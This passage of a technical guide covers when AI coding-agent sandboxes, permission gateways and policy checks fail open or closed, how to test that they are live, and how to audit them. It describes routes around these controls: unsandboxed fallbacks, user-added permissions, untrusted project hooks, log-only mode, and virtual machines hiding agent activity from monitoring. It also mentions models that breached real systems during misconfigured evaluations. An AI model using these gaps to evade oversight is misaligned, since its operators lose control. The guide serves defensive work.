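| Missing dependency | Claude Code can't find a program its sandbox needs | commands run without the sandbox | Claude Code doesn't start | open |
| Insufficient privileges | a GitLab job may not create a sandbox | the agent runs without it | the job fails | open |
| Unreachable policy server | Claude Code can't fetch the company's rules on a new machine | the session starts without them | Claude Code exits | open |
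| Timeout | a security service doesn't answer Copilot Studio within a second | the tool runs | the agent stops | open |
| Unreadable rule file | Claude Code can't read the administrator's settings | the session starts without them | Claude Code doesn't start | depends on the cause |

### Running without the sandbox

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages, one to isolate files and one to carry network traffic to the proxy. Anthropic says that if either is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Permission rules still apply, but the operating system no longer limits what an approved command can do. The packages can also fail when installed. For example, recent versions of Ubuntu block the isolation package by default until someone grants it the necessary privilege.

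An administrator can turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which prevents Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. When a command fails inside a working sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false. This fallback lets users keep the sandbox on when one tool is incompatible with it, but it relies on approval prompts, which Anthropic's testers usually accepted even when the command was dangerous.

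GitLab's remote flows use Anthropic's sandbox software and have the same default. If the software is missing or lacks privileges, GitLab runs the agent anyway and puts a warning in the job's log. The network allowlist then has no effect, and the agent can reach any destination its machine can reach. Few people read the log of a job that succeeded, so a team needs a test that detects when the agent runs without the sandbox.

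A GitLab administrator can require the sandbox, and projects can't turn the requirement off in their own settings. With the requirement on, a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable. But the requirement relies on the sandbox program installed in the job's environment. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls that program, so GitLab says the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such a project.

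For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine or an equivalent network policy on a cluster. This would also help with projects that use their own images, because the project doesn't control the firewall. But the firewall replaces only the sandbox's network limit. The sandbox also keeps the agent from reading SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines.

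Codex has a stricter default on macOS, where OpenAI says it refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it may fall back to a weaker sandbox and refuse only the policies that sandbox can't enforce. The Windows fallback isolates the network less well, so a team that depends on network limits should find out which sandbox its machines use.

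### Late answers and missing rules

Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service, which has one second to allow or block it. If the service is late or returns an error, Copilot Studio allows the call by default. Microsoft's preview documentation says administrators can choose to block the call instead, but a note in the same documentation says without qualification that the tool runs if the service doesn't respond within one second. Pangea, which provides such a service, says Copilot Studio applies the administrator's choice to timeouts, so the note probably describes only the default.

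If 1% of answers arrive late, the default lets 100 of every 10,000 tool calls run unchecked. Late answers probably cluster when the service is overloaded, so the check could be missing for most of a busy hour.

Claude Code can download a company's rules from Anthropic's servers each time it starts. If the download fails, it uses the last copy it downloaded successfully, according to Anthropic. This is a sensible compromise, because most of the rules stay in force during a network failure. But a permission that an administrator has since withdrawn also stays in force, the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in stored results.

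A new machine has no stored copy of the downloaded rules, so if the server isn't working, Claude Code starts without them by default. It still applies any rules the company has installed on the machine. Even when the server works, a session can open without the downloaded rules, because a user who signs in at startup waits at most five seconds for them.

The setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code exit if it can't download fresh rules. To cover the first launch, an administrator has to install this setting on the machine itself. The sign-in commands are exempt, because an expired login may be why the download failed. Any control that fails closed needs a similar exemption so that people can get in to repair it.

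### Damaged rule files

Anthropic says that Claude Code won't start if an administrator's settings file isn't valid JSON, the text format it uses. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator's policy is available, sessions start without it. A company that copied the file to 1,000 laptops with the wrong access rights could have no policy on any of them, and would find out only from Claude Code's status reports.

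A file can also be readable but contain an invalid entry. While Claude Code can't read the list of denied actions, it doesn't apply the accompanying list of allowed actions either. This is safer than the behavior of Cedar, which skips a broken `forbid` rule but still applies the `permit` rules.

Claude Code gives most invalid on/off settings for the sandbox their strictest value. For instance, it treats an unreadable `enabled` as true. An exception is `failIfUnavailable`, the setting that makes the sandbox mandatory. Anthropic didn't want one typing error to stop every session in a company, so Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting and leaves the sandbox optional.

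A hook that finishes without giving a decision doesn't approve the call, and the normal permission rules still apply, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. According to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial guide, a hook that crashes lets the action proceed in most cases, but newer versions have an `onFailure` setting that can block the action instead. A team that relies on a hook should deliberately crash it in a test to see whether the action still proceeds.

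### What mandatory isolation has cost

Products fail open because isolation sometimes stops legitimate work. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default agent configuration kept workflows from starting in new and uncustomized projects when the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the fault to WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can send messages. The sandbox's proxy did not support requests to open these connections, and the new configuration did not route traffic for GitLab's own hosts around the proxy.

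GitLab reverted the change. In the meantime, users could restore their workflows by adding a setup script that installed a particular version of the agent's program. Neither fix turned off the sandbox, so its file and network limits apparently stayed in place. Users should still remove the script afterward, because GitLab can't guarantee a required sandbox in a project that has a setup script.

The outage is good evidence that a sandbox can be disruptive, but weaker evidence for failing open. GitLab's fallback applies only when the sandbox can't start. In this case the sandbox started and the connection failed inside it, so the fallback did not help. Testing the new configuration with the sandbox on would have been more useful.

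In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. If the machine fails now, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault.

The virtual machine still limits the files and network destinations that the agent's code can reach. In the original design, though, no program outside the machine could let a command run unprotected. Anthropic considers the security loss minimal, which is reasonable as long as the loop never runs code on the user's computer when the virtual machine is down.

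Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. This further reduces protection, because the virtual machine no longer limits what those servers do. Administrators decide which servers to allow, as they would for other software.

A company can still require Cowork to run entirely inside the virtual machine. But the administrator's settings file on the computer isn't available there, so Claude Code, which runs Cowork's sessions, can't apply it. A company that chooses this stronger isolation has to check which of its rules still apply.

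### Who may change the rules

Failing closed is of little use if a user or an agent can edit the setting that requires it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives an administrator's *managed settings* priority over the command line, the project's settings and the user's own. But it usually combines lists from these sources, so a developer can add permissions to the administrator's list. The setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` prevents this by making Claude Code ignore permission rules outside the managed settings.

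OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex in a similar way. Its administrators permit only two sandbox modes, one that can read files and one that can also write in the workspace, and users can't override this. Administrators can also list which of Codex's newer permission profiles users may select. When they do, Codex denies every other profile, including any that a later version adds.

Managed settings are only as secure as where they are stored. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the settings file, so companies use device-management software to restore it regularly. Anthropic describes the rules that Claude Code downloads as "a client-side control, not a security boundary," because users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without special rights. It recommends managed devices for stronger enforcement.

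The agent shouldn't be able to change the rules either. The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and GitLab all keep commands from changing the sandbox's own settings. In Codex, the built-in workspace profile protects the project's `.codex` folder this way, so OpenAI recommends basing new profiles on a built-in one.

The sandbox enforces these write limits, so if it fails open, a shell command may be able to change the user's or project's settings. Those changes could last after someone repairs the sandbox. An administrator's file in a protected system folder is safer, because ordinary file permissions still apply without the sandbox.

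Projects can also contain settings, which a stranger may have written. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code processed input from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In one case, this let a hook in the project's settings run without the user's consent.

Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. The fix still depends on the user judging the folder correctly. Managed settings reduce the risk from a wrong judgment because a project's file can't override them, even after the user accepts the prompt.

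### Failure settings for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's permission check fails for an hour and 30 customers want refunds. If it fails closed, the customers have to wait, or staff can review the requests for $30 in total, at the earlier cost of $1 each. If it fails open, the loss isn't capped, because the $50 limit is no longer enforced.

All three of the shop's checks should therefore fail closed. As in Cowork, the parts that don't depend on the broken check can keep working. The timeouts below are starting points, which the shop should adjust after measuring its own response times.

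| Check | Failure mode | Timeout | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions at the gateway | closed: without a decision, the call doesn't run | 1 second, then one retry | staff handle the request; if only a rule update failed, use the last valid rules for up to 15 minutes | refunds and emails are hard to undo, while most customers can wait a few hours |
| Network limit at the proxy | closed: the harness has no other route out | 5 seconds to connect | a second proxy with the same rules, then a web form that goes to staff | a direct route would remove the limit for every program in the harness's environment |
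| Personal-data filter | closed: unscanned text doesn't go to the model, the customer, the tools or the logs | 2 seconds per scan, or 10 just after a restart | a web form for the order number and type of fault, which goes to staff | the shop can't take back data that the model provider has received |

Retrying a permission check is safe because no money has moved. If 1 answer in 1,000 is late and delays are independent, one retry reduces the failure rate to 1 in a million. In an outage, both attempts fail and the request goes to staff. But if the refund tool itself times out, the payment may already have gone through, so the harness should look up the order's status before it tries again.

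If an update fails, a withdrawn permission can keep working for up to 15 minutes, the limit on using old rules. That is too long if the shop discovers fraud, so staff should then disable the refund server's payment credentials immediately.

If the filter fails, a form with fixed choices is a better fallback for the shop than simple patterns. Patterns load almost instantly, but in the test on resumes, patterns alone missed every name that the filter had not been given in advance. The form collects less personal data to begin with, and staff can process it without the model.

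The gateway should also report a fault differently from a refusal by a rule. The agent can then tell the customer that refunds are delayed, instead of telling her that her refund isn't allowed, and the shop's staff know there is a fault to repair.

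## Testing whether the controls are live

The shop's failure settings help only when the software detects that a check has failed. A gateway left in log-only mode reports no fault, and neither does a proxy that the agent's traffic now bypasses. To find such problems, the shop has to attempt forbidden actions on the path the agent uses and see whether they fail. A control is *live* if it passes this test.

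### Six levels of evidence

Suppose the shop's owner asks whether the gateway really blocks refunds above $500. Her staff could offer six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | For the $500 limit | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule exists | the policy file contains it | the gateway runs an older copy |
| 2. The running version has loaded it | the gateway lists the rule | the gateway is in log-only mode |
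| 3. The control is enforcing | the gateway reports that enforcement is on | the agent's calls take another route |
| 4. The agent's traffic crosses it | the gateway's log contains a call that a tester sent through the harness | the rule contains a mistake |
| 5. It refuses a forbidden test action | a request for $501 comes back refused | the money moved anyway |
| 6. An independent observer confirms that nothing happened | the payment company has no record of a refund | another call, or the same call tomorrow, gets a different result |

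A rule can exist without taking effect. GitLab reads a project's sandbox settings only from the default branch, the main version of the project's code. A developer who adds a rule on a separate branch and tests it there is still testing the old rules. Toyoda and colleagues found that the programs of ActPlane, the kernel-level control, failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so they used a single version for their test. A routine system update could therefore disable a kernel check even if nobody has changed its rules.

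Some products list the rules they have loaded, which is level 2 evidence. In a workshop on Docker's sandbox, Collabnix has users display the active rules and look for the origin "remote," which means a rule came from the organization's console.

If the refusal names the $500 rule and the payment company confirms that no money moved, the lower levels must hold too, at least for that call. Regular tests should therefore aim for level 6. The lower levels are most useful after a failed test, when staff can check the route, mode, loaded version and file in turn to find the fault.

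### Full logs with no enforcement

AgentCore's policy engine has two modes. According to AWS, `LOG_ONLY` evaluates each call and logs the decision without enforcing it, while `ENFORCE` also allows or denies the call. If the agent requests a $3,800 refund, the two modes compare like this:

| | `LOG_ONLY` | `ENFORCE` |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine's decision | deny | deny |
| Decision in the log | deny | deny |
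| What the gateway does | sends the call to the refund tool | refuses the call |
| Money paid out | $3,800 | $0 |

Suppose the shop turns on `LOG_ONLY` for two weeks to try out a rule, and nobody switches it back. Six months later, the log shows 4,000 decisions a week, including 60 denials. A manager would probably conclude that the control works, but the gateway has let all 60 forbidden calls through.

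Staff can't find the problem by reading the log, because it records what the engine decided but not what the gateway did. They can find it by looking up a few denied refunds in the payment company's records to see whether any were paid. The shop should also give every log-only period an end date and an owner.

Log-only mode is also risky for testers, because any forbidden action they test is actually carried out. Every test should use an action that would do no harm if the control failed, such as a refund from the shop to itself.

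### Pairing each refusal with a success

A test that only checks whether forbidden requests are blocked can pass even when the system is broken. According to GitLab, its workflows failed to start in June 2026. An agent in an affected project could not have reached a forbidden website, or done anything else, so such a test would have passed throughout the outage.

Each forbidden action therefore needs a similar action that must succeed. For the shop's four controls, including the file limits it needs if it keeps the shell, the pairs could be:

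| Control | Must fail | Must succeed | Independent observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permission | $1 refund to a second card that the shop owns | $1 refund to the original card | payment company's records |
| Network limit | request to an unlisted host that the shop owns | request to the tool gateway | that host's own log |
| File limit | write outside the workspace | write inside the workspace | a program outside the sandbox |
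| Personal-data filter | sending an invented customer's details to the model provider | sending the order number and the type of fault | the proxy that decrypts traffic to the provider |

You learn more from the test when the two actions are more alike. The two refunds differ only in the card, so if one succeeds and the other fails, the difference must come from a rule about cards. A $501 refund on a $40 test order would be a poor test of the gateway, because the refund server might refuse it for exceeding the order's price.

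### Testing a tool permission

The shop can test the rule about cards in these steps:

1. Place a test order and pay for it with one of the shop's own cards.
2. Log in as the test customer and have the harness send a prepared call for a $1 refund to the second card.
3. Check that the refusal names the rule about cards. An expired login would also produce a refusal.
4. Find the decision in the gateway's log.
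5. Wait as long as a refund normally takes to appear, then check that the payment company has no record of one.
6. Send the same call with the original card and check that the dollar arrives.

The test uses a prepared call because a model might decline to write a forbidden one. The gateway would then receive nothing, and the test would have no result. Staff should count this as a missing test, because recording it as a pass would hide a broken gateway.

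Some tests should still include the model, to cover the whole path. GitLab's *Testing AI features* recommends checking elements the developers control, such as a chatbot's name, because the model's wording varies. The shop's test should likewise check whether a refund was issued and ignore any claim by the agent that it couldn't issue one.

The amount rules need their own tests. A $501 refund on a test order for $600 must fail, and a $51 refund must wait until someone in finance approves it.

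### Testing a network limit

The forbidden request should go to a host that the shop owns and has left off the allowlist. The shop can then check the host's log to see whether the request arrived, and if the control fails, nothing goes to an outsider. The tester should first confirm that an unrestricted machine can reach the host, because if the host is down, the request will fail even if the network limit isn't working.

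Each request should have a new random code in its hostname, such as `k7f2.probe.example`. If the shop also runs the DNS server for that domain, it can tell whether the name lookup got out even when the connection failed. The tester should try once through the proxy and once directly, to confirm that the sandbox has no other route.

*Network Enforcement Demo* describes three requests used in Docker's workshop: one to an allowed site, one to a denied site and one to a site that no rule mentions. The request to the unlisted site tests the default. Because the default blocks any site that no rule allows, the request to the denied site tests the deny rule only if an allow rule also covers that site. To test a deny rule on its own, the shop could allow `*.probe.example`, deny `blocked.probe.example` and check that only the denied name fails.

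The workshop's commands print the status code of each response. A code such as 403, which means "forbidden," could come from the proxy or from the site. Testers can tell which by sending the request to a host they own and checking whether it appears in that host's log.

### Claude Code's sandbox probe

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a short test of the sandbox. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, one of which tries to create an empty file, `sandbox-probe`, in the user's home directory. If the file appears and the home directory isn't listed as writable, the user should delete the file and open the sandbox panel to check that the sandbox is on and its dependencies are installed.

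The agent needs to run the test commands itself. Claude Code also accepts commands that the user types after an exclamation mark, but these usually run outside the sandbox, so they would test a different execution path from the agent's.

Anthropic tells users to decline if Claude asks to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, but an existing permission rule can approve the retry without asking. If a user has allowed all `touch` commands, which create files, the probe could fail inside the sandbox and then succeed outside it with no prompt. A file created outside the workspace shows a real gap, whether the sandbox was off or a retry ran outside it. If the sandbox was off, the user needs to turn it on. If a retry created the file, the user needs to turn off retries outside the sandbox or narrow the rule.

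The probe covers only part of the sandbox. Users can turn off the sandbox's file limits while keeping its network limits, so each needs its own test. The file test also doesn't cover commands that the user has set to run outside the sandbox, such as `docker compose`.

### A GitLab flow that reports on itself

GitLab warns users of its remote agent jobs that "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." It recommends testing the sandbox with a flow that prints its own evidence. From the limits that GitLab documents, such a flow could make these attempts:

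| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Write to the working directory | succeeds |
| Write to the home directory | fails |
| Read a dummy key in the SSH folder | fails |
| Contact the company's GitLab site | succeeds |
| Contact an unlisted host that the tester owns | fails |

The dummy key has to exist, because reading a missing file fails with or without a sandbox. Similarly, the forbidden write has to be one that would succeed without the sandbox. GitLab's default image runs as *root*, the user with full rights on a Linux system, so ordinary file permissions won't block the write and only the sandbox can. GitLab's hardened image runs as an ordinary user who can't write to system folders, so a test there should use a folder that user could normally change.

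The attempts must run in the flow, because GitLab runs a project's setup script before the sandbox starts, and a test there would wrongly show that the agent can reach everything. The script also has access to the tokens of whoever started the flow, so GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve changes to the file containing it.

The weakness of self-reporting is that the report comes from inside the environment being tested. If a language model writes the summary, it might also get a result wrong. The flow should print each command's raw output, and someone should compare the network result with the unlisted host's log. GitLab's job log is also worth checking because it shows the sandbox's settings at the start of the flow.

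### Invented customers and a 1% bound

To test the personal-data filter, the shop can add an invented customer to its order records, with a name nobody has, a made-up address and the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes the checksum. When the agent looks up that customer's order, the filter should replace these details before the harness calls the model. The proxy already decrypts requests to the model provider, so it can search each one for the invented details and raise an alert if any appears.

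The record can stay in place after the test. Staff can search logs, crash reports and support tickets for the invented name every week, and any match shows where the filter isn't working. Anthropic used a similar marker after its phishing exercise, when employees shared the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked it up.

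One invented customer shows that the filter is running, but says little about how often it misses. Suppose staff plant 300 varied items and the filter catches them all. If it misses a share *p* of such items, independently of one another, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

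A filter that missed more than 1% of items would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. At that rate, up to about 200 of the shop's 20,000 identifiers could get through. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 items with no misses.

The calculation assumes that the planted items resemble real ones. As the test on resumes showed, a filter can miss one type of data completely, so the shop should also calculate the bound for each type. With 50 items of each type and no misses, the bound is about 5.8%. Copies of one address with different house numbers would hardly count as separate items, because the filter would probably catch all of them or miss all of them.

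### How guardscope measures coverage

Toyoda and colleagues built their tool, guardscope, to measure which actions a control checks. It takes a deployment through five steps:

1. It starts the harness, the control and the tool servers, and loads the policy.
2. It sends one action that the policy must deny. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and the denial appears in the log.
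3. It opens a measurement window and replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It closes the window and collects the records of the control, the harness and Tracee, a separate sensor that uses eBPF to record events in the kernel.
5. It compares the records and classifies each action.

Step 2 is needed because a program can start before its checks work. If the window opened too early, guardscope would count actions as unchecked even though the control would normally have stopped them. The same step would be a sensible precaution before testing a model's ability to attack computer systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

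To match records, guardscope attaches an identifier to each tool call, and the control must copy it from the request into its log. If a logged identifier matches no request, the record is wrong or invented. Actions that bypass the control leave no decision to match, so guardscope gives each one a specific target and looks for that target in the kernel's records.

Because the control's log is only a claim, guardscope checks each denial in it against the kernel's record, which should show no trace of the action. If the log is missing an action that should have passed through the control, guardscope reports this as a finding. It marks some actions as indeterminate. The kernel sensor must also report that it is working, because a dead sensor records nothing and would make every denial look effective. Without the sensor, guardscope still runs but labels its results as self-reported and unverified.

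### What the runs found

Toyoda and colleagues ran guardscope on all eight of their designs. Two of them combined the 15 actions in almost opposite ways:

| Actions | Harness permissions with a gateway | ActPlane in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | all checked | none checked |
| 7 other actions: writing files, starting programs, opening connections and reading credentials | none checked | 6 allowed, 1 denied |
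| 1 network message sent over UDP, which needs no connection | not checked | not checked |
| Total taking effect with no check | 8 | 8 |

A company using harness permissions and a gateway would have a complete record of its agent's tool calls but no record of the other eight actions. The derived coverage table counts programs started through a tool as checked, but the harness's own code started the programs in this workload directly, which would explain why the harness's permission step missed them.

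ActPlane killed the forbidden program as it started. It missed the UDP message because its developers had not covered that kind of event, a gap they document. It also missed the tool calls, which a check in the kernel could cover in principle. Based on the numbers, the two designs together would probably have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran that combination.

In the designs that force traffic through approved routes, the kernel's records confirmed that the workload's two direct network actions never took effect. The gateway's log alone could not have shown this, because the gateway made no decision about those actions.

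The results were stable. A plain HTTP gateway had the same counts with two different harnesses, and five of the designs had the same counts on two types of processor. But the workload covers only four of the 15 action paths, so background processes, scheduled jobs and most other paths remain untested. One successful denial is little evidence of how ActPlane would perform against an attacker. The method should work well in other deployments, because it needs only a fixed set of actions and an observer that the control can't influence.

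### Comparing 1,000 effects with 960 decisions

The shop can make the same comparison on live traffic. A kernel sensor can't read refund amounts, so the payment company's records are the better source for checking refunds.

Suppose these records show 1,000 refunds from the agent's account in a month, while the gateway logged 960 decisions on refunds. Even if every decision matches a different refund, 40 refunds have no logged decision, so the log covers at most 96% of the month's refunds.

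The real gap could be larger. If 25 of the 960 decisions were denials, which should not lead to refunds, then only 935 decisions can match a refund and at least 65 refunds are unexplained. Retries can hide more unexplained refunds, because two decisions may belong to one refund. The shop should match individual records by an identifier sent with each request, and use the totals only as a quick check.

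Each unmatched refund then needs an explanation. Staff may have issued a manual refund with the agent's payment credentials, which separate credentials would prevent. The gateway may have lost log entries during a restart. Or a program may have called the refund server without going through the gateway, which the server should not allow.

A refund that the gateway denied should not appear in the payment company's records. If it does, the gateway is either in log-only mode or not the only route to the refund server.

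### How long a failure can go unnoticed

A control that passed its test this morning may have stopped working since. Suppose the shop tests the gateway every hour and the agent makes 200 calls an hour. If the gateway fails just after a test, up to 200 calls go unchecked before the next test detects the failure. If failures are equally likely at any time, the average is 100 calls. Testing every five minutes lowers the maximum to about 17.

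Tests don't detect an outage that starts and ends between two of them, and with hourly tests such an outage can last just under an hour. Matching refunds against decisions can still reveal it afterward.

Intermittent failures are harder to detect. Suppose that 1% of calls go unchecked because the control sometimes answers late and then fails open. Each hourly test has a 1% chance of hitting the problem, so the chance of detecting it within a day is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. Detection would take 100 hours on average, during which about 200 calls would go unchecked. The shop can find the problem sooner by counting timeouts.

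The shop should also test right after every change that could affect a control, such as an edit to the rules, a new tool, a harness update, a different container image or a new operating system kernel. GitLab's June 2026 outage showed that the shop should also test after a supplier's update. GitLab runs a small set of tests continuously against its live service, and advises keeping such tests few because they are slow and can fail when a model provider has an outage.

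### When denials fall to zero

A sudden absence of denials can mean that a rule has disappeared or that traffic is taking another route. The shop can detect this sooner if denials are normally frequent. If denials occur independently and average 12 a day, the chance of a day with none is *e*^−12, about 6 in a million, so one such day is enough for an alert. If they average two a day, the chance is *e*^−2, or about 14%, and alerting after one day without denials would cause a false alarm about once a week.

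An hourly test that attempts a forbidden action should add 24 denials a day to the log. If the log shows no test denial for two hours, either the test, the control or the logging has stopped working, and staff should find out which. They should also label the test denials so that these don't hide a change in the denials from ordinary use.

This alert wouldn't catch a gateway in log-only mode, because the gateway still logs denials. Only the payment company's records would show that the test refund went through.

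A rise in denials also matters because it might come from a prompt injection or from a new rule that blocks ordinary work. OpenAI has an AI agent read Codex's logs when security software on an employee's computer flags something unusual. The agent's analysis helps the security team tell expected behavior and honest mistakes from events that need a response.

### What a virtual machine hides

That process starts with an alert from *endpoint detection* software, which monitors a computer's programs and files for suspicious activity. Running an agent in a virtual machine can prevent such alerts. Anthropic reports that security teams at companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The computer runs the whole virtual machine as a single program, and the isolation that contains the agent also blocks the monitoring.

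Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a company collects the logs once a day, a morning attack could be over long before anyone sees it in them.

A company can regain some visibility into the virtual machine by monitoring where it meets the rest of the computer, such as at shared folders and network connections. Records made there are also harder for the agent to change. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive an agent gaining full control inside it. Logs written inside might not, so the machine should send each event out as soon as it happens.

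Tools that collect agent activity can also have delays. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes a beta dashboard that can include agents on developers' computers. Sessions from Codex and Cursor, another coding agent, arrive every 30 minutes. At 200 calls an hour, an agent could make 100 calls before any of them appeared. The dashboard comes with a command that checks whether sessions are being recorded, but a company still needs deny tests for its controls.

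### What an auditor should receive

An auditor has to determine both whether the controls would work if they ran as described and whether they ran that way for the whole period. SOC 2, a common standard for reports on a company's security controls, makes the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over several months.

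For the refund agent, the shop could provide:

| Sound design | Operation over time |
|---|---|
| the rules, with the reason for each | every change to them, with its approval and the tests that followed |
| a diagram of the request path and the actions each check covers | the monthly comparison of refunds with gateway decisions |
| the failure setting for each check | every outage, its length and what the agent did during it |
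| the test pairs and their expected results | every test result, including failures and missing tests |
| who may change or suspend a control | every period in log-only mode or with an exception |

Security standards already require much of this. GitLab (2026) says that SOC 2, PCI DSS for payment cards and FedRAMP for US government cloud services require documented evidence that a company tested, reviewed and approved each change before release. It also argues that scans that follow a fixed procedure make better audit evidence than reviews by a language model, which can give different results for the same code. The shop's prepared calls have the same advantage, because an auditor can repeat them and compare the results.

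Missing results matter as much as failures. Hourly tests over 90 days should produce 2,160 results. If the shop hands over 2,148 results, all passes, the pass rate is 100%, but 12 results are missing. If those 12 were consecutive, there was a 13-hour gap between recorded passes, when the agent could have made 2,600 calls with no evidence that the gateway was working.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records. GitLab's dashboard lets a company download an unchangeable copy of an agent's session, including the prompt, the tools and the model. The copy may contain customers' details, so the company should mask them before giving it to the auditor, but leave in the identifiers that link each call to its decision.

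The auditor should choose a few forbidden actions without telling staff in advance, then watch the tests and check the results in the payment company's records. They should also ask for proof that the tests can fail, since a test that has passed every hour for a year may be checking for the wrong error message. Every few months, the shop can switch a copy of the gateway to log-only mode, connect it to a mock payment service and run the usual tests. The forbidden refund should go through, and the test should report a failure.
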